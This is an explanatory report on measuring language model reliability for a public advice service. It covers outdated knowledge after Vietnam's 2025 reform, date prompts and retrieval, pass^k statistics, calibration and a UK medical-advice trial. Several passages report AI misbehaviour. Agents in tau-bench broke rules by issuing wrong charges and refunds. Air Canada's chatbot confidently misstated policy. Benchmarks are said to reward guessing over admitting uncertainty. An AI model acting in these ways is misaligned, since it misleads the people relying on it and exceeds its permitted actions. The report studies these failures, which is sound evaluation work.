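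Phan and Nguyen's benchmark, ViAdminShift, examines a single change in much more detail. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and its 10,035 wards and communes to 3,321. The researchers used official tables to write 7,995 questions, such as which province an old address is now in. They also tested 67 models on smaller sets of questions. These included GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are close to the best models now available.

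A model counted as knowing about the reform if it placed at least half of 80 old addresses in the right new province when the question mentioned the reorganisation. Only 20 of the 67 models passed, and Gemini 4 Argon failed. Three runs with too many empty answers did not count, so the true number of passes may be slightly higher.

Even the models that passed knew some parts of the reform much better than others. GPT-6, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 named the correct successor for all 29 provinces that had been absorbed into one with a different name. When a question mentioned the reform and asked for a ward's new name, they were right only 40%, 65% and 46% of the time. Some of those failures were empty replies. Still, a model can know a reform's main changes without knowing the details, so one cutoff date cannot describe what it knows. In the advice service, a model may know that the heating allowance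 went up but not know the new rate.

### What adding the date does

A model that has learned a new fact may still answer with the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,746 changes of office-holder on four small open models, none of which is a current leading model. The paper compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new names after a plain question and after one beginning with "As of" and a date.

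In the study's main result, adding a date restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of conflict cases, where the model favours the old name by default but can produce the new one. These cases made up only 4% to 10% of the facts that each model could recall with a date. In Llama 3.1 8B, they made up about 7% of all the facts, while the old name was more probable for over half. A conflict was defined partly by a dated question favouring the newer name, so some of the high recovery rate follows from that definition. The result shows that models can produce the newer name in some cases where they give an outdated answer, but not that adding a date corrects most outdated answers.

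ViAdminShift provides stronger evidence because it uses written answers from models that people can buy. When the question had no date, 14 of the 20 models that knew about the reform gave only the new province for 11% of old addresses or fewer. GPT-6 was one of the 14, while Opus 5.5 gave only the new province for 52%. When the question began with "as of" and a recent date, six models reached 100%. The date helped some models much less. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose only to 20%, although it reached 78% when the question mentioned the reform.

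A tester who asks plain questions may therefore conclude that a model lacks information about a change when it has it. But questions that mention the change will overstate how well the model serves callers, who often don't know that anything has changed.

A question that names an abolished district could reasonably be read as asking about the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards using names that were valid after the reform. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, so the wording explains much of the effect for those two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. A caller who uses the old name of a benefit could similarly get the old rules from some models, so the service should test both names.

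**Where to put the date.** Operators often put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. In a follow-up test on 80 addresses with the province left out, putting the date there did little for models answering without extended reasoning. Ten of 12 still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. For GPT-6, putting "as of" and the date in the question instead cut these old-province answers by 74 percentage points. With reasoning on, a date in the question eliminated them in seven of eight models. Offering a tool for looking up the date hardly helped, because five of six models without reasoning never used it. These are single runs on small sets, which Phan and Nguyen calculate can detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

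**Unchanged facts.** Adding a date can also make a model change an answer that is still correct. With the date added, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed unchanged wards in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on those wards fell by 18 to 21 points. ViAdminShift could detect this because it includes places the reform didn't affect. The advice service should therefore rerun its questions about unchanged facts whenever it adds a date, and subtract any losses from the gains.

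**Answers that give both versions.** Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone for 2% of the old addresses, but mentioned the new province in 86% of its answers. It usually gave the old province and then added that the province had changed. Software that reads only the first name would mark these answers as outdated. Two people read a sample of old-first answers from several models and judged that about a third gave the new province as the final answer. The advice service could classify such answers by the figure a caller would act on and have a person read the unclear ones.

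Including a date in the question is also an unreliable way to get past information. When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the recommendation in an older guideline and gave the guideline's year, its accuracy was 37.7%, compared with 79.7% for current guidelines. A caller appealing against an old decision could easily be given this year's rule instead of the one that applied at the time.

### How much search helps

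A date can only bring out what a model has already learned. For everything else, it needs current documents. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, measured the effect of supplying them to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all well behind current models. The researchers collected dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, after all three models' cutoffs. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software finds relevant passages and adds them to the question. GPT-4o's results with a basic version were:

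| Type of question | From training alone | With retrieved facts |
|---|---|---|
| One fact from 2024–25 | 14.8% | 86.7% |
| Several dates, same subject | 3.2% | 50.5% |
| Several subjects and dates | 5.1% | 25.4% |
| Facts from before 2024 | 61.3% | 9.9% |

Retrieval made the biggest difference when a single fact was enough, but it made most of GPT-4o's answers about earlier years wrong. The collection contained only facts from 2024 and 2025, and the model seems to have relied on those even when they did not contain the answer. In the researchers' own system, the model first writes down what it remembers of the relevant history. GPT-4o scored 64.0% on the older facts with this step and 6.3% without it. If the advice service gives its model only this year's guidance, answers about last year's claims could get worse, so the service should keep old guidance in the collection with clear dates.

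More capable models with live web search also make mistakes. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without search on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, drawn from three existing benchmarks. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The scores are lower than most users would see, because the writers of 64 of the questions revised each one until leading models failed.

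The choice of search tool mattered as much as whether the model could search. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0% and 36.1% with two outside search services, both below its score without search. Qwen3.8-27B scored higher with every search tool than without one. A published score for a model with search therefore applies only to that model with that search tool.

### Finding the step that failed

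With search on, a model can get an answer wrong in three ways. It may not search, or may search for the wrong thing. It may search sensibly but find only old or irrelevant pages. Or it may find the right page and misuse it.

Failure to search at all, which was common for Gemini 3 Flash in the CIVI study, is easy to find in the logs. To separate the other failures, Hu and colleagues used a procedure that the advice service could copy:

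1. Check whether the pages that the model retrieved contain the information needed for the right answer.
2. If they don't, read the search queries. A query with the wrong year, for instance, is the model's mistake. If the query was reasonable, the search tool failed.
3. Give the model only the right pages and ask again. If it still fails, it has trouble understanding them.
4. If it succeeds, add back the other pages that it retrieved, then ask once more. If it now fails, those pages distracted it.

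The researchers ran steps 3 and 4 even when the search had failed, so one wrong answer could have two causes. Problems with using the pages contributed to 89% of GPT-5.4's reviewed failures and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Problems with queries or retrieval contributed to 28% and 23%. The percentages and significance tests correspond to just 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 had missed 43 questions in total, and the researchers had set aside cases where the reference answer or the grader was at fault. The results are fairly strong evidence that, on these questions, the two models had more trouble using good pages than finding them, but this may not hold for simpler questions.

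To find out which pages cause trouble, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of documents for the same 144 questions. Every set included the right pages:

| Documents supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the right pages | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| With republished old claims and invented ones as well | 43.1% |
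| The same documents, with their web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages did less harm than the other kinds, partly because the model could often rely on the newest document. This fails when the newer page covers a different case, such as the rate in another part of the country. The model also depended heavily on dates and website names. Swapping the dates on old and current pages cut accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the website names in the sets with false pages cut it by 23.6 points. An official site that puts a new date on every old page after a redesign could cause the same kind of mistake.

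Asking the model to judge each document before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when false pages were present. With only outdated and off-topic pages, this step lowered accuracy slightly, from 55.6% to 52.8%. It therefore seems more useful for searching the open web than for searching official guidance.

Models with prior knowledge of a change seem less likely to give outdated answers. When Phan and Nguyen supplied both old and new passages about Vietnamese places, seven small models without knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for five models with that knowledge, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. Those five were also mostly larger, so general ability may explain the difference instead.

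The closest evidence to the advice service's problem comes from customs law. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about 644 official documents from Bangladesh, where new notices amend older ones and each version remains correct for its own period. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none of the current leaders. For most written answers that depended on one date, a wrong date meant a score of zero, however accurate the rest was. The best average accuracy across all question types was 68.5%. When the question included text from a version that did not apply, the best result was 26.7%. The models were much better at finding the right version than at rejecting a wrong one, which matters to a service whose callers may paste in an old letter.

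With search on, Model A failed to give a current answer to 50 of the 200 invented questions. Staff could combine the four classes with the three kinds of search failure, giving each question only the earliest cause to keep the table simple:

| Earliest cause (invented) | Outdated | Otherwise wrong | Declined | Total | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, or a poor query | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | Require a search and put the date in the query |
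| No current page found | 6 | 2 | 11 | 19 | Add missing guidance and label old versions |
| Right page found but misused | 9 | 8 | 6 | 23 | Supply fewer pages or try another model |

The largest group is the 23 questions where Model A had the right page. Requiring a search every time would not help with those, but a different model might. Staff could test this easily by giving Model B the same saved pages, so that any difference in the answers comes from how the two models use the pages.

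## Measuring whether a model is right every time

Giving two models the same saved pages allows a fair comparison on one attempt, but callers will ask the chosen model the same question many times, and its answers can vary. Models usually generate text partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues explain that even with that randomness switched off, answers can differ because of small numerical effects, which can depend, for example, on how many other requests the provider's computers are handling.

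### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt does not affect the next. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The top formula gives the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the bottom one gives the probability that all k succeed. To score a whole test, the tester calculates the value for each task and averages the results.

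Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes and estimates

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of those runs, and five of them avoid the failure. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Every choice of four runs includes a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. A tempting shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the fourth power, which gives 48% here. On average, this shortcut makes pass^4 look too high.

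Two invented models show why the average score isn't enough:

| Invented results, 100 tasks | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always solves 90 tasks, never solves 10 | Solves every task 90% of the time |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 66% |
| pass^10 | 90% | 35% |
| pass@4 | 90% | over 99.9% |

A leaderboard that runs each task once would give these models the same score. Which one is better depends on the work. If software can check every attempt, such as by running tests on code, the erratic model is nearly perfect, because one of its first few attempts will almost certainly succeed. The advice service's callers can't check answers this way. If four callers ask the erratic model the same question, the chance that at least one gets a wrong answer is one in three.

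The steady model's failures are also easier to manage if staff can find them. They could send questions on the ten topics it gets wrong to an adviser, but there is no such list for the erratic model. The service can make the erratic model more accurate by running it several times and giving the caller the most common answer. If its errors are independent, a majority of three runs would be right about 97% of the time and a majority of five about 99%, but voting doesn't help the steady model. Real models fall somewhere between the two, and the model graders that gained little from majority votes behaved more like the steady one.

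For a job with several different steps, average accuracy matters more than consistency. On jobs made up of four different tasks chosen at random from the 100, the steady model completes 65% and the erratic one 66%. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. This is true for long jobs. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a model that is 96% accurate at each step fails more than half of 17-step jobs, and one that is 98% accurate fails more than half of 35-step jobs.

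### Easy questions, sixteen times

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around repeated success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. Of these, 316 include a picture and 228 are text only. In one, the model sees a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. Others involve basic arithmetic or following a simple formatting rule.

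The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes the scoring rule, family pass^4. A model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, making 16 right answers. Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code. The designers may have used the estimate above to calculate a four-attempt result for each prompt from its six answers, then multiplied the results for the four prompts. In that case, a single wrong answer among a family's 24 would cut the credit from 1 to one third.

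The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, and all scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient counterpart of family pass^4. On family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

A model has many chances to make a mistake in 16 answers, so a drop of more than ten points for the leaders is less alarming than it looks. Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on single attempts. If its errors had been spread evenly and at random, its family pass^4 would have been 0.978^16, or about 70%. It scored 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. On these prompts, Astra is much closer to the steady model than to the erratic one.

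People make mistakes on the exam too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly and that the raters averaged 90.8%, which is lower than the top models' scores on single attempts. With independent errors, someone who was right 90.8% of the time would answer four prompts in a row correctly only 68% of the time. These figures give no reason to think that people would beat Astra under the same rule.

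The result is also not an everyday error rate. The designers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that the failure look absurd to people. These rules excluded questions that all five models answered correctly every time, which may be a large share of the questions people ask.

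This filter could also have affected the ranking. It used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the filter made the exam slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took the top two places on single attempts. The effect may be small, but it is a reason not to choose between companies on a lead of a few points. Chance is another reason, since a score near 85% on 136 families has a standard error of about three points.

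Later editions may also be selected for questions that models get wrong. Rojas reports that Google is running a public competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and that the winning entries should help shape future versions of the exam. A lower score on a later edition could therefore mean only that people had found harder questions.

The kind of error also matters for the advice service. Mistakes in reading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text. The service would avoid most of them if it accepted only typed questions, but not if it let callers send photographs of letters.

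### Four dimensions for agents

Humanity's First Exam covers single replies, but an agent can vary in more ways. It may reach the right result by a different route each time, spend fifty times as much on one run as on another, or break a rule on the way to a correct outcome. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. They had each agent attempt every task five times. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats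 and the names of data fields.

**Consistency** covers whether the agent succeeds every time, whether it takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether its costs stay stable. The measure of success is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady model above would score 1 and the erratic model 0.64. Anyone who copies the formula should take it from the conference paper, because an early preprint contained a mistake in this calculation.

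**Robustness** is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that normally solves 80% of tasks but solves 60% when they are reworded scores 0.75.

**Predictability** is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

**Safety** has a narrow meaning here, which is whether the agent stays within set rules and how serious its violations are:

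safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity

GPT-4o judged the violations and rated the severity of each as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that committed a violation of the highest severity in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99 for safety.

| Dimension | Main results |
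|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency was low for all models. Agents chose similar actions across runs but varied their order, and their costs varied widely on GAIA. |
| Robustness | Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats. They differed much more in how well they coped with reworded instructions, especially on GAIA. |
| Predictability | Newer models' confidence was closer to their overall success rate. Their ability to tell which tasks they would fail generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. |
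| Safety | The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

Agents recovered more dependably from a failed tool than from a harmless change of wording. The GAIA results were poor probably partly because the tasks are open-ended, so a slightly different reading of the instructions can lead the agent to do an entirely different search. τ-bench allows fewer actions, which limits the effect of such differences. The advice service is like GAIA in this respect if its model searches the web, and like τ-bench if the model can only look up a fixed set of guidance.

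The researchers tested one agent program per benchmark, and the results could differ with other software. They also turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in the study.

### Whether reliability lags behind capability

Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability has improved much less than accuracy could come partly from how they measure it. Because constant failure counts as consistent, an agent that starts to succeed at a task some of the time gains accuracy and loses consistency:

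| Invented results, 100 tasks | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easier tasks | Always succeeds | Always succeeds |
| 60 harder tasks | Never succeeds | Succeeds 80% of the time |
| Average accuracy | 40% | 88% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| pass^4 | 40% | 65% |

The newer agent is better by any standard that would matter to a user, including the number of tasks it solves four times in a row. Yet the consistency measure falls by more than a third, and it will return to 1 only when the agent solves the 60 harder tasks every time.

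Some models in the study were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks than on its easier ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because the models failed the hardest tasks every time. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers attribute this to larger models knowing more ways to approach a task, but repeated failure by the smaller models could produce the same pattern.

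Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score, so it cannot explain a flat trend on its own. Predictability makes up a third, and it can also fall as an agent improves. The study measures it with a Brier score, reversed so that 1 is best. Suppose an agent states its true average success rate as its confidence on every task. It scores 0.91 if it succeeds 10% of the time, 0.75 at 50%, and 0.91 at 90%. An agent that improved from 10% to 50% would therefore score lower on predictability, even though its stated confidence matched its average success rate in both cases.

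Consistency scores are easiest to interpret when two models have similar accuracy, because very accurate models are bound to be consistent. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². It can be anything from 0 to 1 at 50% accuracy, but must be at least 0.64 at 90% and 0.92 at 98%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model must be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, where two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. The steady and erratic models are an example, so the researchers' case for measuring reliability separately is sound.

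Several of the findings don't depend on the problem with the consistency measure. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time, harmless rewording still reduced some models' accuracy, and on GAIA newer models were no better at telling their successes from their failures. These findings show that recent agents remain unreliable. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is weaker. Plotting accuracy and pass^k against release date would be a better test of it. In the invented table, accuracy rises by 48 points and pass^4 by 25, so reliability lags there but still improves a great deal.

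### Confidence, and when to decline

A model that is sometimes wrong is easier to use if it can warn people when it might be wrong. Air Canada's chatbot gave no sign of doubt when it told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the answer.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They sorted the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculated

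calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and the bars mean the size of the gap in either direction. Here are invented results for 100 of the advice service's questions:

| Stated confidence (invented) | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

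The calibration score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20), or about 0.91. The model is overconfident in every group, but its accuracy rises with its confidence. If staff send every answer below 90% confidence to an adviser, the model handles half the questions with 90% accuracy instead of all of them with 74%.

Good calibration alone is not enough for staff to decide which answers to check. If a model assigned 74% confidence to every answer and 74% of them were correct, it would be perfectly calibrated, but staff could not tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. They also need a measure of discrimination. This takes pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer and calculates the share in which the model was more confident about the correct one. A model whose confidence carries no information scores about 50%.

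Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones, and Claude models were generally the best. But on τ-bench every agent was badly overconfident, and for most, accepting only the most confident answers was no better than accepting answers at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The agents were better calibrated on GAIA, where Opus 4.7 tended to be underconfident. A faulty answer key can make a model seem worse calibrated than it is, because some of its confident correct answers are marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for nearly every agent.

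Some benchmarks discourage models from saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument by comparing models to students taking an exam. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only raise the score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would score 60 with no wrong answers if it declined to guess, but about 70 with about 30 wrong answers if it guessed. A leaderboard would rank it higher for guessing, so developers who want a high rank have a reason to train models to guess.

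Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model the rule in advance. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the tester wants the model to answer. With probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the guesser in the example would get 70 − 90 = −20 while the decliner kept its 60. The right threshold for a real service depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a referral to an adviser.

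Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. On the medical guideline test TempoMed-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points higher than GPT-4o but gave far more wrong answers. If declined and unreadable answers score zero, GPT-4o overtakes Llama once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a third of a point. The comparison is only illustrative, because neither model was told about a penalty and either might have answered differently if it had been.

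Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and then declines or passes the question to a person. Under that rule, a model that declined every question could look reliable, so the service should report the share of questions answered next to the share answered correctly. It can also calculate pass^k twice, first counting only questions the model answered correctly every time, then counting all questions it never answered wrongly. A question answered correctly three times and declined once would fail the first count but pass the second, because no caller would have received false information.

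### How many runs to make

Before testing, staff need to decide what counts as a failure and what the test conditions will be. Pan and colleagues consider a reliability claim meaningless without both. For the advice service, a wrong start date might count as a failure even if the rate is right, but awkward wording would not. The test conditions should match the planned service, including the amount of randomness in the model's settings.

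To estimate pass^4, staff need at least four runs of each question. The agent study used five runs and Humanity's First Exam used six. So few runs are enough to estimate an average over a whole test, because chance errors on individual questions largely cancel out. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, variation between runs gives the pass^4 estimate a standard error of about 2.1 points with four runs per question, 1.7 with six and 1.4 with eight. Extra runs do not reduce the error from the choice of questions, so after five or six runs, staff time is usually better spent writing more questions.

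Small numbers of runs also make models look more consistent than they are. If an agent succeeds at a task exactly half the time in the long run, its true outcome consistency is 0, but after five runs the formula gives 0.20 on average, because five runs cannot split evenly. Readers can still compare models that had the same number of runs, but the gaps will look too small. Replacing (2p − 1)² with 1 − 4p(1 − p) × K ÷ (K − 1), where K is the number of runs, removes the bias.

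Staff need many more runs to vouch for a single question. If a model gets it right every time, the possible failure rate shrinks slowly:

| Runs, all correct | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that this many runs would reveal a 10% failure rate | Chance that they would reveal a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 88% | 18% |
| 60 | 5% | 99.8% | 45% |
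| 300 | 1% | nearly 100% | 95% |

A model that gets a question wrong almost half the time could therefore still answer it correctly five times in a row. Running all 500 questions 300 times would mean grading 150,000 answers, which is more than the service can manage. It could instead run every question six times, then run the 20 where a wrong answer would do the most harm 60 more times each, for a total of 4,200 answers. One wrong answer shows that the model isn't right every time, so staff can stop running a question once the model gets it wrong, unless they want to know how often that happens.

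The runs should use several wordings of each question. Repeating one sentence 60 times shows only how the model responds to that sentence, while callers will use dozens of others, and rewording affected many agents more than broken tools did. Staff could write six versions of each important question and run each version ten times. If the failures all come from one version, the model has trouble with that wording, but if they are scattered across versions, it is unreliable on the question itself. Spreading the runs over several days also helps, because a problem with search results or the provider's computers on one afternoon could otherwise affect every run.

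These counts apply only to the system staff tested. Pan and colleagues advise recording every change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow and retesting whatever the change could affect, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. If the provider replaces the model after 60 correct runs, staff have to start counting again from zero.

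## Measuring whether a model helps in real work

A model that has answered correctly 60 times in a row may still save no time. Callers may leave out the fact that decides their case, and advisers may take as long to check an answer as to write one. To find out whether the model is worth having, the advice service has to compare the same work done with and without it.

### Planning the comparison

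The service can plan its trial in six steps:

1. Name the outcome and whose it is. The service may want shorter calls, while callers want the right payment on time.
2. Choose a comparison without the model, such as advisers working as they do now with their usual search tools.
3. Assign cases at random where possible, after each call has arrived, so that nobody can steer the easy ones towards the model.
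4. Record what each error costs as well as whether one occurred.
5. Follow up once mistakes have had time to surface, which for a benefit claim could take months.
6. Report results separately for groups chosen in advance, such as new and experienced advisers.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, give the quantity that such a trial measures a formal definition. They call it utility, the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal because they used an AI system:

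U = C_after − C_before

Here C is a list of measures, such as speed and accuracy, for one kind of person with one goal in one setting at a stated time. "Before" can mean what the person could do before the system arrived, or can do today without it. In an invented example, an adviser handled 15 questions an hour before the service had a model, and now handles 20 with it and 13 without it. The model adds seven questions an hour today, but the adviser's unaided rate has fallen by two.

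Their framework has four stages, which they illustrate with an imaginary coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. Its vendor reports a benchmark score of 89% and says engineers finish tickets 32% faster.

1. List the people affected and what each group wants. For the coding assistant these are senior, junior and security engineers, managers, and the people who use the finished software.
2. Decide what would count as an improvement for each group and choose measures that capture it. A benchmark score says nothing about whether junior engineers are learning their trade.
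3. Predict how using the system could change people over time, for instance by depriving juniors of practice.
4. Measure the results of people alone, the system alone and the two together, then repeat the measurement later and report it for each group.

In the example, utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review, differences that a single average would not show.

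The paper proposes the framework but does not try it on a real deployment. To show why it is needed, Mondal and Bhardwaj give 28 cases in which good scores went with disappointing results. They chose these cases and describe no sampling method, so the list cannot show how often such failures happen. Several cases, including a hospital's sepsis alert and a score for predicting reoffending, do not involve generative AI. Others rest more on plausible worries about learning than on measured harm. The definition of utility is still useful, because an evaluator who uses it has to say who is supposed to benefit and compared with what.

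### Putting a price on errors

Suppose a right answer from the model saves the service five minutes, a wrong one costs 60 minutes to put right, and a referral to an adviser costs one minute. Two invented models then compare as follows:

| Minutes saved per case (invented) | Model that always answers | Model that refers some cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 92% × 5 = 4.60 | 88% × 5 = 4.40 |
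| Referrals | 0 | 9% × −1 = −0.09 |
| Wrong answers | 8% × −60 = −4.80 | 3% × −60 = −1.80 |
| Total | −0.2 | +2.5 |

The model that always answers would lead by four points on a leaderboard that counts right answers, but using it would lose time. Given these times, a model that never refers a case must be right more than 92.3% of the time (60 ÷ 65) to save any time. If a model can estimate its chance of being right, it should answer only when that chance is above about 91%, because below that level a referral loses less time on average.

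The service may not know exactly how much time a wrong answer loses, so it should check how much the conclusion depends on the 60-minute figure. The model that refers some cases is the better of the two if a wrong answer loses more than about six minutes, but it no longer saves time if a wrong answer loses more than about 144 minutes. A rough guess is therefore enough for staff to choose between the models, but they need a better estimate before deciding whether to use either.

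Checking every answer changes the time saved again. Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches three-quarters of the wrong answers, and the adviser then handles those cases in the usual way. The model that always answers now saves 0.4 minutes instead of losing 0.2. The other model's saving falls from 2.5 minutes to 1.1, because advisers now spend most of their time confirming correct answers.

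Counting only staff time also leaves out harm to the caller, who may lose far more than an hour if wrong advice costs them a month's rent. The service could set a separate limit on such errors, because a good average can hide them. A small pilot can also miss them. If 3% of answers are wrong, a pilot of 50 cases has about a one-in-five chance of containing no wrong answers, and the measured saving would then be around 4.4 minutes instead of the true 2.5.

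Benchmarks that mark answers only as right or wrong cannot show how large the mistakes are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) therefore returned to a 2016 statistics competition in which teams of experts wrote programs to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, the same instructions and had it write 20 separate scripts. Three did not run. Eight were about as accurate as the middling human entries, and none of the 20 matched the best. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large.

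An average over the 17 working scripts would not represent any of them. But the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. An analyst would immediately reject a result that was off by 100 billion standard deviations, but somebody in a hurry might believe the results of another script, whose typical error was about three. The service should therefore also record whether a wrong answer was easy to spot. Any adviser would question a benefit rate of £2,300 a week, but last year's rate of £21 looks reasonable.

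### Medical advice for the public

The clearest evidence that a good model can fail to help comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

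The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and searched the conversations for relevant conditions. That makes it possible to see where the right answer went missing:

| Share with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
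| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants did not tell the model enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only some of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss occurred after the model replied. It typically suggested about two conditions. Only a third of its suggestions were correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking the right ones.

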